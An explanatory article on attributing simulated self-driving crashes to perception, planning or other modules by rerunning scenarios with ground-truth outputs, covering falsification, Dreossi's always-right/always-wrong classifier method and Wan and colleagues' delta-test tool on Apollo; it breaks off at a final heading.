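# Attributing simulated driving failures to perception or planning by ground-truth replay

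## What does it mean to blame a simulated crash on perception or on planning?

Ground-truth replay is a method for tracing a crash in a driving simulator to one part of the software that drove the car. A tester replaces that part's output with correct values, reruns the scenario, and checks whether the car still crashes. The correct values, called the ground truth, come from the simulator, which computes the position and speed of everything in its world.

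Developers test automated driving systems in simulators because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and unsafe to stage with real people. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of more than 15 billion simulated miles for the robotaxi company Waymo alone. Engineers cannot study every failure by hand at that scale, so they need a procedure for deciding which part of the software to examine.

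### The modules and their messages

Many driving systems consist of modules, separate programs that pass their results to one another as messages. Wan and colleagues describe five: perception, prediction, localization, planning and control. They are easiest to understand by following a single object through the chain, such as a car that brakes hard in front of the ego vehicle (the car the driving system controls).

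The ego vehicle's cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, record the scene. Perception turns the recordings into a list of road users with their position, size, class and velocity, so the braking car becomes an entry such as "car, 30 metres ahead, 12 metres per second". A single image gives little information about speed, and a detector can lose an object for a frame or two, so perception also includes tracking, which links detections of the same object over time into a track. Prediction uses the track to compute the car's probable path over the next few seconds. Planning combines this path with the ego vehicle's position, which localization estimates from the sensors, to compute a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds. In this case, the trajectory should slow the ego vehicle down in time. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the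 brake, throttle and steering.

All of this repeats many times a second. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, each module usually runs at 10 hertz or more, and some run at 100 hertz. Wan and colleagues count 600 to 1,200 runs of even a slow module in a simulated test of one or two minutes. A single message from the planning module can contain over a thousand numbers.

Not every driving system is modular. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys end-to-end systems, in which developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving around the final driving task. Many of these systems still produce object data or a map of occupied space along the way, but their failures can be harder to debug than those of a modular system. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026)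 excludes end-to-end systems partly because many debugging methods need access to the modules. Ground-truth replay also needs this access, because the tester must have a place to insert the correct values.

### Closed loop and open loop

In an open-loop test, a tester feeds a driving system a recording of a real drive and compares the system's planned trajectory with the one the human driver took. The system's output doesn't affect the next camera image, which comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a simulated car, and the simulator generates sensor data for the car's new position.

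Suppose the planned trajectory brakes a little late. In open loop, this is a small deviation from the human's trajectory, and the next frame is unaffected. In closed loop, the ego vehicle is now closer to the car ahead, so perception works from different images and planning has less room. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous scenarios, gives this feedback as the reason a trajectory that looks reasonable against a recording can turn out differently in an interactive test. Shaw and colleagues describe the same feedback as a key difficulty in debugging, because the modules run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario and their outputs keep changing the sensor data that follow.

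Closed-loop tests also differ in whether other road users react. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark based on real traffic, the simulator generates the ego vehicle's sensor data while the other cars follow their recorded trajectories. This makes a test easy to repeat, but the other cars do not brake or swerve for the ego vehicle.

### How a falsifier finds a failure

Most ordinary simulated drives end without incident, so testers search for the ones that do not. A falsifier is a program that varies the settings of a scenario (when a pedestrian steps out, how hard the car ahead brakes) until it finds a run that violates a stated requirement. A basic requirement, which Wan and colleagues use, is a safe distance:

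dist(ego, O, t) ≥ c, for every object O and every time t

Here dist is the shortest distance between the box around the ego vehicle and the box around object O at time t, and c is a constant that the tester chooses. A plain pass or fail would be a poor guide for the search, because a long series of passes contains no hint of where to look next. The falsifier therefore computes a margin of satisfaction, also called robustness, for each run:

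ρ(s) = [minimum of dist(ego, O, t) over all O and t] − c

where s stands for the settings of the run. The falsifier looks for settings that make ρ as small as possible. A run with ρ below zero violates the requirement, and its settings are a failed scenario.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example that uses speed instead of distance. A simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With one throttle setting, the speed peaks at 119.6, so the margin is about 0.4 and the run passes. With another, it reaches 120.2, so the margin is about −0.2, the run fails and the search ends. The margin does not always change smoothly with the settings, so falsifiers mostly try settings and compare the margins without computing gradients. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose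 the settings, and on 14 of 21 requirements it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied falsification to the complete software of a real automated car. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The falsifier drew three settings at random: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A test failed if the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests. In a comparable experiment with a crossing car, *Scenic* (2020) set the threshold at 5 metres and ran 2,000 scenarios on each of two maps. With thresholds like these, a failed scenario may be a close pass rather than a collision.

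### One crash, several possible faults

The formula for ρ uses distances between the ego vehicle and other objects, but no module's output. It reduces a run with thousands of messages to one number, and a negative value doesn't identify which message was wrong.

Suppose the ego vehicle runs into the back of the braking car from the earlier example. Wan and colleagues list four faults, any of which alone could cause this crash, and the collision would look the same from the outside in each case. Perception may have failed to detect the car. Prediction may have received the detection but continued the car's path as if it were not braking. Planning may have received a correct predicted path but computed a trajectory that braked too late. Control may have received a good trajectory but applied the brake too weakly or too slowly.

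Looking for errors in the messages and working forwards from them is no more reliable. Many errors are harmless, because the missed object is still far away or because tracking retains it until it is detected again, so a complete list of the errors in a run would not show which one caused the crash.

A real crash shows how much an investigator can learn from the messages. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Wan and colleagues describe the crash using the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. The driving system first detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision and classified her as a stationary vehicle. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, she was in the car's lane. The system now classified her as an unknown stationary object, and planning computed a trajectory around her, although she was moving. The system did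 not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the collision. The changes in classification had cleared her tracking history, which made her predicted path wrong.

An investigator with these messages can rule out control, since the car followed its planned trajectories. But the investigator cannot tell from them whether prediction could have done better with the input it had from perception, or whether planning would have handled someone crossing there even if the predicted path had been correct.

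Testers who assign failures by judgement sometimes blame two modules. *DynNPC* (2024), a paper on finding violations caused by the driving system itself, describes a side collision between two cars turning left from opposite directions. It attributes the collision to prediction, because the predicted path of the other car was inaccurate, and to control, because the ego vehicle shook as it turned. That may well be right, but the analysis doesn't establish whether one of these faults alone would have caused the collision.

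Alternatively, the tester can ask whether each fault was a but-for cause, meaning that the failure would not have happened without it. The tester reruns the failed scenario with the same settings, replaces one module's output with values computed from ground truth, and leaves the other modules unchanged. If the violation disappears, that module's errors were a but-for cause; otherwise they were not, though both conclusions have exceptions.

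### What "blame" can mean

Whoever assigns the repair usually most needs to know which module caused the crash. Wan and colleagues point out that different teams tend to develop perception, prediction and planning, and a bug report sent to the wrong team wastes time. Before attributing a failure to a module, a tester has to decide whether it counts, because a scenario in which another car rams a stationary ego vehicle is poor evidence of bad planning. Where the modules come from different suppliers, the answer may also have financial consequences. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) lists supplier liability as one purpose of its method.

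These people do not all mean the same thing by blame, and researchers working on driving systems have had little time to distinguish the meanings. Shaw and colleagues searched a decade of publications up to early 2025 and found 15 papers on debugging such systems. They propose separate definitions for locating a fault, explaining a failure and repairing it. But under "locating" they look for modules that are both faulty and responsible for the failure, which are two different properties.

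Gössler and Aştefănoaei use a small example to show the difference between breaking a rule and causing a failure. Three programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each has its own time slot. Program B starts early, while A is still using the resource, and the two collide. Program C also starts early, but the resource is free by then. B and C both broke their rules, but only B caused the failure.

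A module breaks its specification when it receives acceptable input but doesn't produce the output it had to deliver. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies this test to a chain whose last module outputs 3 where the limit is 2. The last module's specification applies only if a certain input is at most 5, and that input was 7, so the module did not break its specification. The fault lies in the module that produced the 7, because its input was acceptable and its output should have been at most 3.

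Driving systems rarely allow such a clean check, because many of their modules are learned. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts learned modules with tax software, where each intermediate sum is either right or wrong for its inputs and an engineer can trace an error back to the first wrong sum. Nobody expects an object detector to be right on every image. A simulator can show that an entry in the object list is off by a metre, but somebody has to set the tolerance that determines whether a metre is too much.

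Developers also need to know which module to change. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that captions images with three learned modules: a detector lists what is in the image, a language model writes candidate sentences, and a ranker picks one. They had people correct the output of one module at a time and ran the rest of the program on the corrected version, as a swap does in a driving simulator. Correcting the detector's output improved the system by 18 per cent, the language model's by 3 per cent and the ranker's by 27 per cent. The designers had assumed that the detector was the better place to start. In one case, a correction made the caption worse. The detector had listed a computer that was not in the picture, and after the list was corrected, the caption mentioned a person who was not there either.

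The module that causes a crash may have met its specification, and the best repair may be to a different module. Suppose that perception takes half a second to show in the object list that the car ahead has begun to brake. Its specification allows a full second, but planning keeps a following distance that leaves no room for any delay. At 20 metres per second, the ego vehicle covers 10 metres in that half second, and it crashes. The crash disappears when the scenario is rerun with a ground-truth object list, so the delay was a but-for cause. Yet perception met its specification, and the sensible repair is probably to make planning keep a longer following distance. The rerun can establish that the delay was a cause, but developers also need a specification to judge whether perception breached it, and some idea of each change's drawbacks to choose the repair.

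## Did the hazard really occur, and could perception have made a difference?

A scenario can be marked as failed even though the car never came too close to anything, if the falsifier measured distances with a detector and the detector made a mistake. The car may also have crashed in a situation where perfect perception would not have helped. A tester should check for both before looking for the faulty module.

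### Recomputing the violation from ground truth

The margin ρ defined earlier uses the true distance between the ego vehicle and other objects. Some testing tools instead use an estimate from a learned model. One reason is that developers may want to monitor the same requirement on a real car, where there is no ground truth about which objects exist (*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, 2023). Another is that some conditions are hard to express in positions and speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot's gripper "holding" an object. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that evaluates requirements on the output of object detectors and trackers in CARLA, a driving simulator.

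When ρ comes from a detector, a negative value can mean that the car came too close or that the detector was wrong. Suppose that the limit c is 5 metres and the ego vehicle passes a parked van:

| Time | True distance | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 9.0 m | 8.7 m |
| 3.5 s | 7.4 m | 4.2 m |
| 4.0 s | 6.5 m | 6.3 m |
| 4.5 s | 7.8 m | 7.9 m |

At 3.5 seconds the detector's box for the van is much too long. The smallest estimated distance is 4.2 metres, so the falsifier computes ρ = 4.2 − 5 = −0.8 and returns a failed scenario. The smallest true distance is 6.5 metres, which gives ρ = 6.5 − 5 = 1.5. The failure is spurious, and there is no crash to attribute. This check needs no rerun because the simulator's log of the original run contains the true positions.

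Kapoor and colleagues measured how often a learned requirement differs from the truth, in robotics rather than driving. Their monitor converts each camera image into a list of numbers and compares that list with the one for a reference image. If the two lists are similar enough, the monitor reports that, for example, the robot has reached its goal. In a simple simulated navigation task, 87 per cent of these reports were correct, and the monitor detected 83 per cent of the true events. With a threshold chosen to miss fewer events, it detected 93 per cent, but only 79 per cent of its reports were correct. On recordings of real robots, its output matched the true labels 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024.

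A falsifier that relies on such a monitor will probably do worse than these averages. It searches for the lowest ρ, and an underestimated distance lowers ρ just as a real near miss does, so the search tends towards scenarios in which the detector is wrong. The opposite error is harder to notice, because if the detector overestimates the distance in a real near miss, ρ stays positive and the falsifier never returns the scenario. Rechecking the returned failures cannot recover that scenario, so it is better to compute ρ from the true distance from the start when the simulator can supply it.

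Falsifiers can also return spurious failures because they search an approximation of the system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that looks for failures in a neural network approximation and then simulates each one in the actual model. If the simulated run never enters the unsafe region, the method discards the failure, removes its settings from the search and searches again.

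A detector error that caused no hazard is still worth reporting, but under a different requirement. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) sets separate requirements for collisions and sensor errors. R1 prohibits collisions, based on the true distance. R2 requires a sensor to detect a visible object within a set time, and R3 limits how long a large position error may last. Both compare the sensor's output with the simulator's ground truth. Another requirement, R5, prohibits prolonged hard braking when no collision is likely. In the example above, the false 4.2 metres might have made the ego vehicle brake hard for no reason. That would be a real violation of R5, and a tester could attribute it to a module in the usual way.

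### Comparing an always-right and an always-wrong classifier

Once the tester knows that the violation was real, the next question is whether perception could have changed the outcome. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, developed a method that answers this for a whole range of scenarios. They designed it to make falsification cheaper. The driving system in their main example contains an image classifier that decides whether there is a car ahead, and its input is a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. The number of possible images is 256 to the power of 1.8 million, far too many to search. Their method first finds the scenarios in which the classifier's answer matters, and only then looks at images:

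1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find out which scenario settings satisfy the requirement. Call the margin in these runs ρ⁺(s). Nobody has to generate an image for this step, because the classifier's answer is known in advance.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong. Call the margin ρ⁻(s).
3. Select the settings for which ρ⁺(s) is positive and ρ⁻(s) is not. Dreossi and colleagues call this set the region of uncertainty.
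4. Search for images that belong to this region and that the actual classifier gets wrong.
5. Run the complete system, with the actual classifier, on those images. If the car crashes, the method has found a real failure. Otherwise it updates the region and continues.

The first two steps divide the scenarios as follows:

| | Safe with the always-wrong classifier | Unsafe with the always-wrong classifier |
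|---|---|---|
| **Safe with the always-right classifier** | Safe either way | Perception decides |
| **Unsafe with the always-right classifier** | Correct perception makes things worse | Unsafe either way |

Scenarios can fall in the bottom left cell, which Dreossi and colleagues do not discuss. If the ego vehicle correctly detects an obstacle at the edge of its lane and brakes hard, a car following closely may hit it from behind, whereas both cars would have passed the obstacle if the ego vehicle had missed it. Their algorithm reports every scenario that fails with the always-right classifier as a failure, without running it with the actual one, which could be a mistake for scenarios in this cell.

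### The emergency-braking example

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to a simulated emergency brake. The ego vehicle starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary car, and must keep the distance between them above zero. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on the camera and the classifier, which can put it into a warning mode earlier. The classifier can therefore affect only runs that start more than 30 metres away, and the region of uncertainty lies there.

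The classifier was AlexNet, an image-recognition network. To find its errors, Dreossi and colleagues generated road images, varying the other car's distance, its position across the road and the brightness. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, including in dark images. They then ran the complete system on several of these misclassified images. The car crashed from a starting speed of 25 miles per hour and a distance of 40 metres (with a margin of −24.60), from 27 miles per hour and 45 metres (−23.86), and from 31 miles per hour and 56 metres (−24.38).

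In three other scenarios, the misclassification was harmless. The margins were 9.93 when starting from 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, 7.40 from 24 miles per hour and 35 metres, and 7.67 from 25 miles per hour and 45 metres. So a misclassification in the region of uncertainty doesn't always end in a crash.

Dreossi and colleagues also changed two of the crashes so that the classifier got the image right. They kept the speed and distance the same and moved only the other car, to the side of the road in the image. The margin rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other. The only relevant change is that the classifier's answer is now correct, so this is close to a swap and is good evidence that the missed detection was a but-for cause of both crashes.

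In a contrasting case, another network, Inception-v3, missed a car only 4.88 metres away. At that distance the system uses radar and ignores the classifier, so the error made no difference. Starting from there, the approaching car crashed at any initial speed between 4 and 40 miles per hour, whether the classifier was right or wrong.

### "Unsafe either way" does not mean that planning is at fault

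Some crashes that happen with an always-right classifier are unavoidable, so not all of them can be attributed to planning or control. In the scenarios that start at 4.88 metres, whether the car can stop in time depends on its speed. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 17.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 20 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second), so no driving system could have avoided the crash. From 4 miles per hour, it needs about 20 centimetres, so a crash at that speed looks like a fault in the braking logic or in the model of the car. But both crashes fall in the same cell when the two runs are compared.

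Falsifiers tend to find unavoidable crashes. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the only requirement is to avoid collisions with moving objects, the search will produce road users that deliberately drive into the ego vehicle, and a sufficiently powerful opponent will always succeed. They suggest applying the requirement only to static objects, or adding assumptions about when the ego vehicle can be expected to avoid a collision. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a "false rejection" when a system fails a test because the situation was too difficult. A tester can screen out the clearest cases with a stopping-distance calculation like the one above, but swerving and the movements of other cars make most real scenarios harder to judge.

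### Errors between always right and always wrong

A classifier that is wrong in every frame is the worst case only if more errors always make things worse. In the Uber crash that Wan and colleagues describe, changes in classification cleared the pedestrian's tracking history. A system that had given her the same wrong class throughout might have kept the history and registered that she was moving. Neither the always-right nor the always-wrong run contains such alternating errors, so a scenario can pass both and still fail with the real classifier. If a falsifier returns such a scenario, the tester should look at the timing of the errors as well as their number.

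The method also assumes that there is only one way to be wrong. This works for a classifier that outputs "car" or "no car", but the object list in a full driving system contains positions, sizes and velocities. To build an always-wrong version of that list, someone would have to decide how wrong each value should be and in which direction. Overestimating a velocity might cause unnecessary braking, while underestimating it might cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that real driving systems combine cameras, lidar and radar, and that their method would have to scale up substantially to handle them. They also estimate the boundaries of the regions from sampled runs, so a scenario close to a boundary may be placed in the wrong region. Finally, a classifier may not make the same mistakes on real images as on generated ones.

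For a single failed scenario, the always-right run (essentially a ground-truth replay of perception) is more useful than the always-wrong run, which helps show how much the scenario depends on perception.

### Most module errors do no harm

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how often a module's errors lead to a failure, in a preliminary study with Pylot, a modular driving system, in CARLA. They took 100 scenarios that normally ended safely and added random noise to the output of one module at a time. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the box around each detected object. For prediction and planning, they moved the points of the trajectories. They used three levels of noise and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the maximum size of the noise and the average share of scenarios that then failed:

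| Module | Mild noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10%: 3% failed | 20%: 6% failed | 50%: 19% failed |
| Prediction | 0.1 m: 1% failed | 0.5 m: 17% failed | 1 m: 45% failed |
| Planning | 0.1 m: 3% failed | 0.2 m: 15% failed | 0.5 m: 31% failed |

More than half of the scenarios stayed safe even with strong noise, whichever module received it. The 6 per cent figure for moderate perception noise may be slightly too high, since the three repeats listed in the paper (3, 1 and 9 per cent) average about 4.

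We cannot conclude from these figures that prediction is more fragile than perception, because a 50 per cent error in a box and a one-metre error in a trajectory point have no common scale. The results also varied between repeats. Strong perception noise caused failures in 29 per cent of scenarios in one repeat and 9 per cent in another. Wang and colleagues report no repeats without noise, so some of the failures under mild noise may be ordinary variation between runs.

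A more important limitation is the kind of error tested. The perception noise changed boxes but never removed one, so the study provides little evidence about pedestrians the detector misses completely. Random errors may also partly cancel out across frames, whereas a misaligned sensor shifts every object in the same direction for the whole drive.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies lasting faults of this kind. Its tool, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in Apollo, which combines data from both sensors. FADE first runs each scenario without a fault. If no violation occurs, it runs the same scenario again with the fault and counts any violation that appears. Besides collisions, violations include blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach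 the destination. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier work on camera failures for omitting the fault-free run, since some of the violations it found might have happened without the fault.

Tian and colleagues tested every fault in 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. Seven of the camera faults caused fewer than 3 violations per 100 scenarios on average, including a misaligned camera (0.6), mist on the lens (0.2) and dust (1.8). Others caused many more, such as overexposure (28.1) and a broken lens (34.2). The lidar faults all caused between 51 violations, for noise in the sensor's circuits, and 95, for a lidar that pointed in the wrong direction. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's taking distances mainly from the lidar. The lidar can make up for a poor image, they explain, but the camera cannot correct a distance that the lidar measured wrongly.

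For each fault, FADE searches for the settings that do the most harm, such as the angle of the lidar or the size of the raindrops, and it found more violations this way than with random settings. Its numbers therefore don't estimate how often a faulty sensor would cause trouble in ordinary driving. The low camera figures are more convincing because Apollo tolerated those faults even under settings chosen to make it fail, while the high lidar figures are closer to a worst case. The lidar figures are not purely a product of the simulator, though. Tian and colleagues tried to recreate a selection of the violations with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users, and reproduced 60 per cent of those from a covered lens and 82 per cent of those from a tilted lidar.

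The two studies suggest that the harm depends less on whether a module made an error than on how large the error is, how long it lasts and whether another part of the system can compensate. Tuncali and colleagues are cautious about their requirement R4 for a similar reason. R4 identifies runs where a sensor fails to locate a visible object accurately for a set time and a collision follows soon after. They write that such a run suggests a correlation but does not necessarily show that the sensor caused the collision.

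## How is a failed scenario rerun with perfect components?

Dreossi and colleagues' always-right classifier replaces one module that gives a yes-or-no answer. In January 2024, Wan and colleagues extended the idea to a complete driving system. Their tool takes a failed scenario, uses ground-truth replay to find the module at fault, and selects one message for the developer to examine first. Nushi and colleagues had already corrected one module's output at a time with their captioning program in 2016, but Wan and colleagues describe their work as the first to attribute driving violations automatically. They cite a survey that counted more than 30 papers on testing driving systems in four years, and they knew of none that analysed the causes of the violations.

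The tool also draws on a common debugging method, in which a tester removes part of a program's input and reruns the program to see whether the failure remains. Robotics researchers have done the same with the obstacles around a robot. This identifies the obstacles that matter for a failure, but not the module responsible. Messages are harder to remove than obstacles because another module needs them as input. If a tester deletes the object list, planning can't work properly, and the rerun tests a broken driving system. Wan and colleagues therefore replace messages with correct values, and they call whatever supplies those values an idealized component substitute.

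### The delta test

The tool's basic operation is the delta test, written dtest. Let M be the set of all messages from the failed run, and let A be any subset of M that the tester wants to correct. The delta test works as follows:

1. Rerun the scenario with the same settings.
2. Wherever a message in A would occur, insert an ideal message instead.
3. Let the modules compute all other messages as usual.
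4. Return "violation" if the car breaks the requirement again, and "safe" if it doesn't.

If A is empty, the rerun is the same as the failed scenario, so dtest(∅) = violation. If A contains all of perception's messages, the other modules work with a ground-truth object list throughout. A can also contain part of a module's output, such as every perception message from the 300th onwards. The real perception module then supplies the object list for the first part of the run, and the simulator supplies it for the rest.

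In the rerun, the modules recompute the messages outside A instead of reusing those from the failed run. The rerun is therefore a closed-loop test of what the rest of the driving system would have done with better information.

The simulator's data provides ideal values for perception, prediction and localization. This data includes where other road users will go next, because each scenario gives them fixed paths. For ideal control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory. The requirement may concern the distance to other objects, the speed limit or whether the car reaches its destination.

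### Finding the module

The tool starts with planning and then tries the other modules one at a time:

1. Replace the output of every module except planning, and rerun. If the violation remains, attribute it to planning and stop.
2. Otherwise, replace only perception's output and rerun. If the violation disappears, attribute it to perception and stop.
3. Do the same for prediction, then control, then localization. Attribute the violation to the first module whose replacement averts it.

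Planning needs separate treatment because there is no perfect planner to substitute for the one being tested. Perception has a right answer in every frame, such as the position of the car ahead, which the simulator can supply. But many trajectories may be safe, and Wan and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to find the best one in the time a car has to react. They add that a developer with a flawless planner would not need to test it for errors.

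The tool identifies planning failures by elimination. If the car still fails when planning receives correct information and the car follows the planned trajectories exactly, planning is the only module left that could be at fault. If the car passes, planning can evidently handle the scenario, and the fault must lie elsewhere. The evidence against planning is less direct than the evidence against the other modules, because the tool never runs the scenario with a correct plan. When it attributes a crash to perception, by contrast, it has run the scenario with correct perception and the crash did not happen.

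According to the paper's text and a diagram that Wan and colleagues published with a demonstration in February 2024, the tool replaces every module except planning. In the published pseudocode, however, the first rerun replaces prediction, localization and control, but not perception. The difference may be harmless. Ideal predictions come from the scenario's fixed paths, so perception errors cannot reach planning if planning gets all its information about other road users through prediction.

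For the same reason, the order of the later reruns matters. In the Uber crash described earlier, the pedestrian's predicted path was wrong because perception kept changing her class, which cleared her tracking history. Ideal perception would have given prediction an unbroken track, and ideal prediction would have supplied the right path whatever perception had detected, so either replacement alone might have averted a crash like this in simulation. Because the tool replaces perception first, it would attribute the crash to perception, where the error began. If it replaced prediction first, it would attribute the crash to prediction, even though that module may have worked as well as its input allowed.

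If the first rerun is safe but no single replacement prevents the violation, the pseudocode returns no module, because Wan and colleagues assume that only one module is at fault.

### Finding the message

Knowing the module still leaves the developer with hundreds of messages to read, so the tool selects one. For every module except planning, it looks for the last message that could still have made a difference. In symbols, it looks for message i of module c such that

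dtest(messages i to the end of c) = safe

dtest(messages i + 1 to the end of c) = violation

Wan and colleagues chose the last such message because early errors, made while an object is still far away, are often harmless. A developer who started with the earliest wrong message would waste time on them.

Testing every possible starting point would take hundreds of reruns, so the tool uses a binary search, which halves the range each time. Suppose that the ego vehicle approaches a parked car at 20 metres per second and perception misses the car throughout. To keep the example small, suppose that perception sends only 16 messages, one every 5 metres, from a distance of 80 metres down to 5. The ego vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, and it must keep at least 2 metres away from the parked car. If planning brakes as soon as the parked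 car appears in the object list, the search runs like this:

| Rerun | Ideal messages | Distance at the first ideal message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 16 | 45 m | Safe |
| 2 | 12 to 16 | 25 m | Violation |
| 3 | 10 to 16 | 35 m | Safe |
| 4 | 11 to 16 | 30 m | Safe |

The search ends at message 11. When the replacement starts there, the ego vehicle stops 5 metres short of the parked car. When it starts one message later, the vehicle has only 25 metres to stop in and ends with no gap. The two reruns differ only in whether message 11 is replaced, so that message must have been wrong. But messages 1 to 10 were just as wrong, so the search finds the last chance to prevent the crash, and that chance may come long after the fault first appeared.

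For 1,000 messages, the search needs about ten reruns. It assumes that correcting perception later is never safer than correcting it earlier, which isn't guaranteed under closed-loop feedback. Because timing differs slightly between runs, the tool matches messages in the rerun to those in the original by the car's position, velocity and acceleration.

For planning, the tool instead returns the first plan that breaks a requirement, because later bad plans may only be consequences of earlier ones. Once the ego vehicle is 10 metres from an obstacle at high speed, for example, every possible trajectory ends in a crash. The tool can find the first bad plan without any reruns, because each planning message contains the car's intended positions and speeds for the next few seconds. It can check these directly, for example by testing whether the planned trajectory passes too close to another object.

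### A case from start to verdict

Wan and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a car that stops unnecessarily. Two stationary objects, which could be cardboard boxes, are off the road, one on each side of the ego vehicle's lane. After stopping, the car never moves again, so it fails the requirement to reach its destination.

The scenario came from PlanFuzz, an earlier tool that searches for situations where a planner is needlessly cautious. Wan (2025), in *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects*, reports that PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws of this kind in three planners. An attacker could use them to block a road with a few boxes.

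Any module could have caused the stop. Perception might have placed a box in the middle of the lane, for example, or localization might have put the car too far to one side. The record of the drive contains more than 1,000 module runs.

The tool first replaces the output of perception, prediction, localization and control. Planning now receives the exact positions of the boxes and the car, and the information that the boxes will not move. The car still stops, so the tool attributes the violation to planning, and no further reruns are necessary. It then searches the planning messages and returns the first one that breaks a requirement. The whole analysis took 3.1 minutes.

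This verdict is correct, as Apollo's code shows. When Apollo checks whether a lane is free, it adds a safety margin to each obstacle. In Apollo 5.0, where PlanFuzz discovered the flaw, the margin was always 0.4 metres. If two boxes stand at the edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the planner calculates 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres of free space. The car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked.

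Wan and colleagues also used the selected message to find the faulty code. A common way to locate a bug is to compare the lines of code that a program executes in passing and failing tests. Shaw and colleagues explain that this is difficult for driving systems because a module runs many times in a scenario, and it is hard to say which runs passed and which failed. The delta test and the check of the plans identify one planning run that clearly failed. Wan and colleagues compared it with a run without a violation from PlanFuzz's earlier test cases. Of about 400,000 lines of code, the failed run executed only 53 that the other run did not, and these included the check for free space.

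The replay contributed only part of the impressive 53-line result. The comparison also needed a very similar run that passed, which PlanFuzz happened to provide. The case is also favourable for attribution because nothing in the scene moves except the ego vehicle, and planning makes the same mistake with perfect information as without it.

### Results on known faults

Wan and colleagues tested the tool on Apollo 7.0 with the LGSVL simulator. They needed failures whose cause they already knew, and no collection of these existed. They started with 9,711 code changes that Apollo's developers had accepted, searched them for words such as "collision", and read the candidates to work out what each bug had done and how to trigger it. This produced six usable bugs, and they added two from PlanFuzz.

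Seven of the eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception. Only two caused collisions. The others made the car pass an obstacle dangerously, cross a line, break a speed limit, stop following its lane, get stuck at a stop sign or fail to stop at its destination. The tool identified the right module and the right message for all eight. It took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes for the planning bugs and 17.2 minutes for the perception bug.

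To cover the other modules, Wan and colleagues also inserted faults into Apollo's messages. They used five types of collision from US crash reports: with pedestrians, cars ahead, immovable objects, parked cars and parts of the road such as a divider. The perception faults included missed objects and wrong distances or velocities. The results were as follows:

| Module with the fault | Number of faults | Module identified | Message identified | Average time |
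|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 17 | 100% | 100% | 17.2 min |
| Prediction | 5 | 100% | 100% | 15.1 min |
| Planning | 11 | 100% | 100% | 2.7 min |
| Control | 5 | 100% | 80% | 20.3 min |
| Localization | 1 | 100% | 100% | 19.6 min |

The tool scored 80 per cent for control because it missed one case out of five. In that case, it selected a message less than a second away from a faulty one, probably because the car's movements in the rerun no longer matched the original closely enough. The 100 per cent for localization is based on a single fault.

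The times are consistent with the number of reruns needed. Identifying a planning fault takes one rerun and a check of the recorded plans. Faults in other modules need several reruns to find the module and about ten more for the binary search, and each test lasts one to two minutes. Wan and colleagues say that an experienced researcher in their team often needs half a day or a whole day to understand a single run. The comparison is informal, but the difference is large enough that the tool would probably save time even if that estimate were far off.

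They also report a reduction rate of at least 98.5 per cent for the real bugs, which Wan presents in the dissertation as a saving of manual effort. The rate is 1 − 1/|M|, where |M| is the number of messages in the run, so it is 99.9 per cent whenever the tool correctly selects one message out of 1,000. It doesn't measure how long developers take to repair a bug with or without the tool.

### What a benchmark of known faults can show

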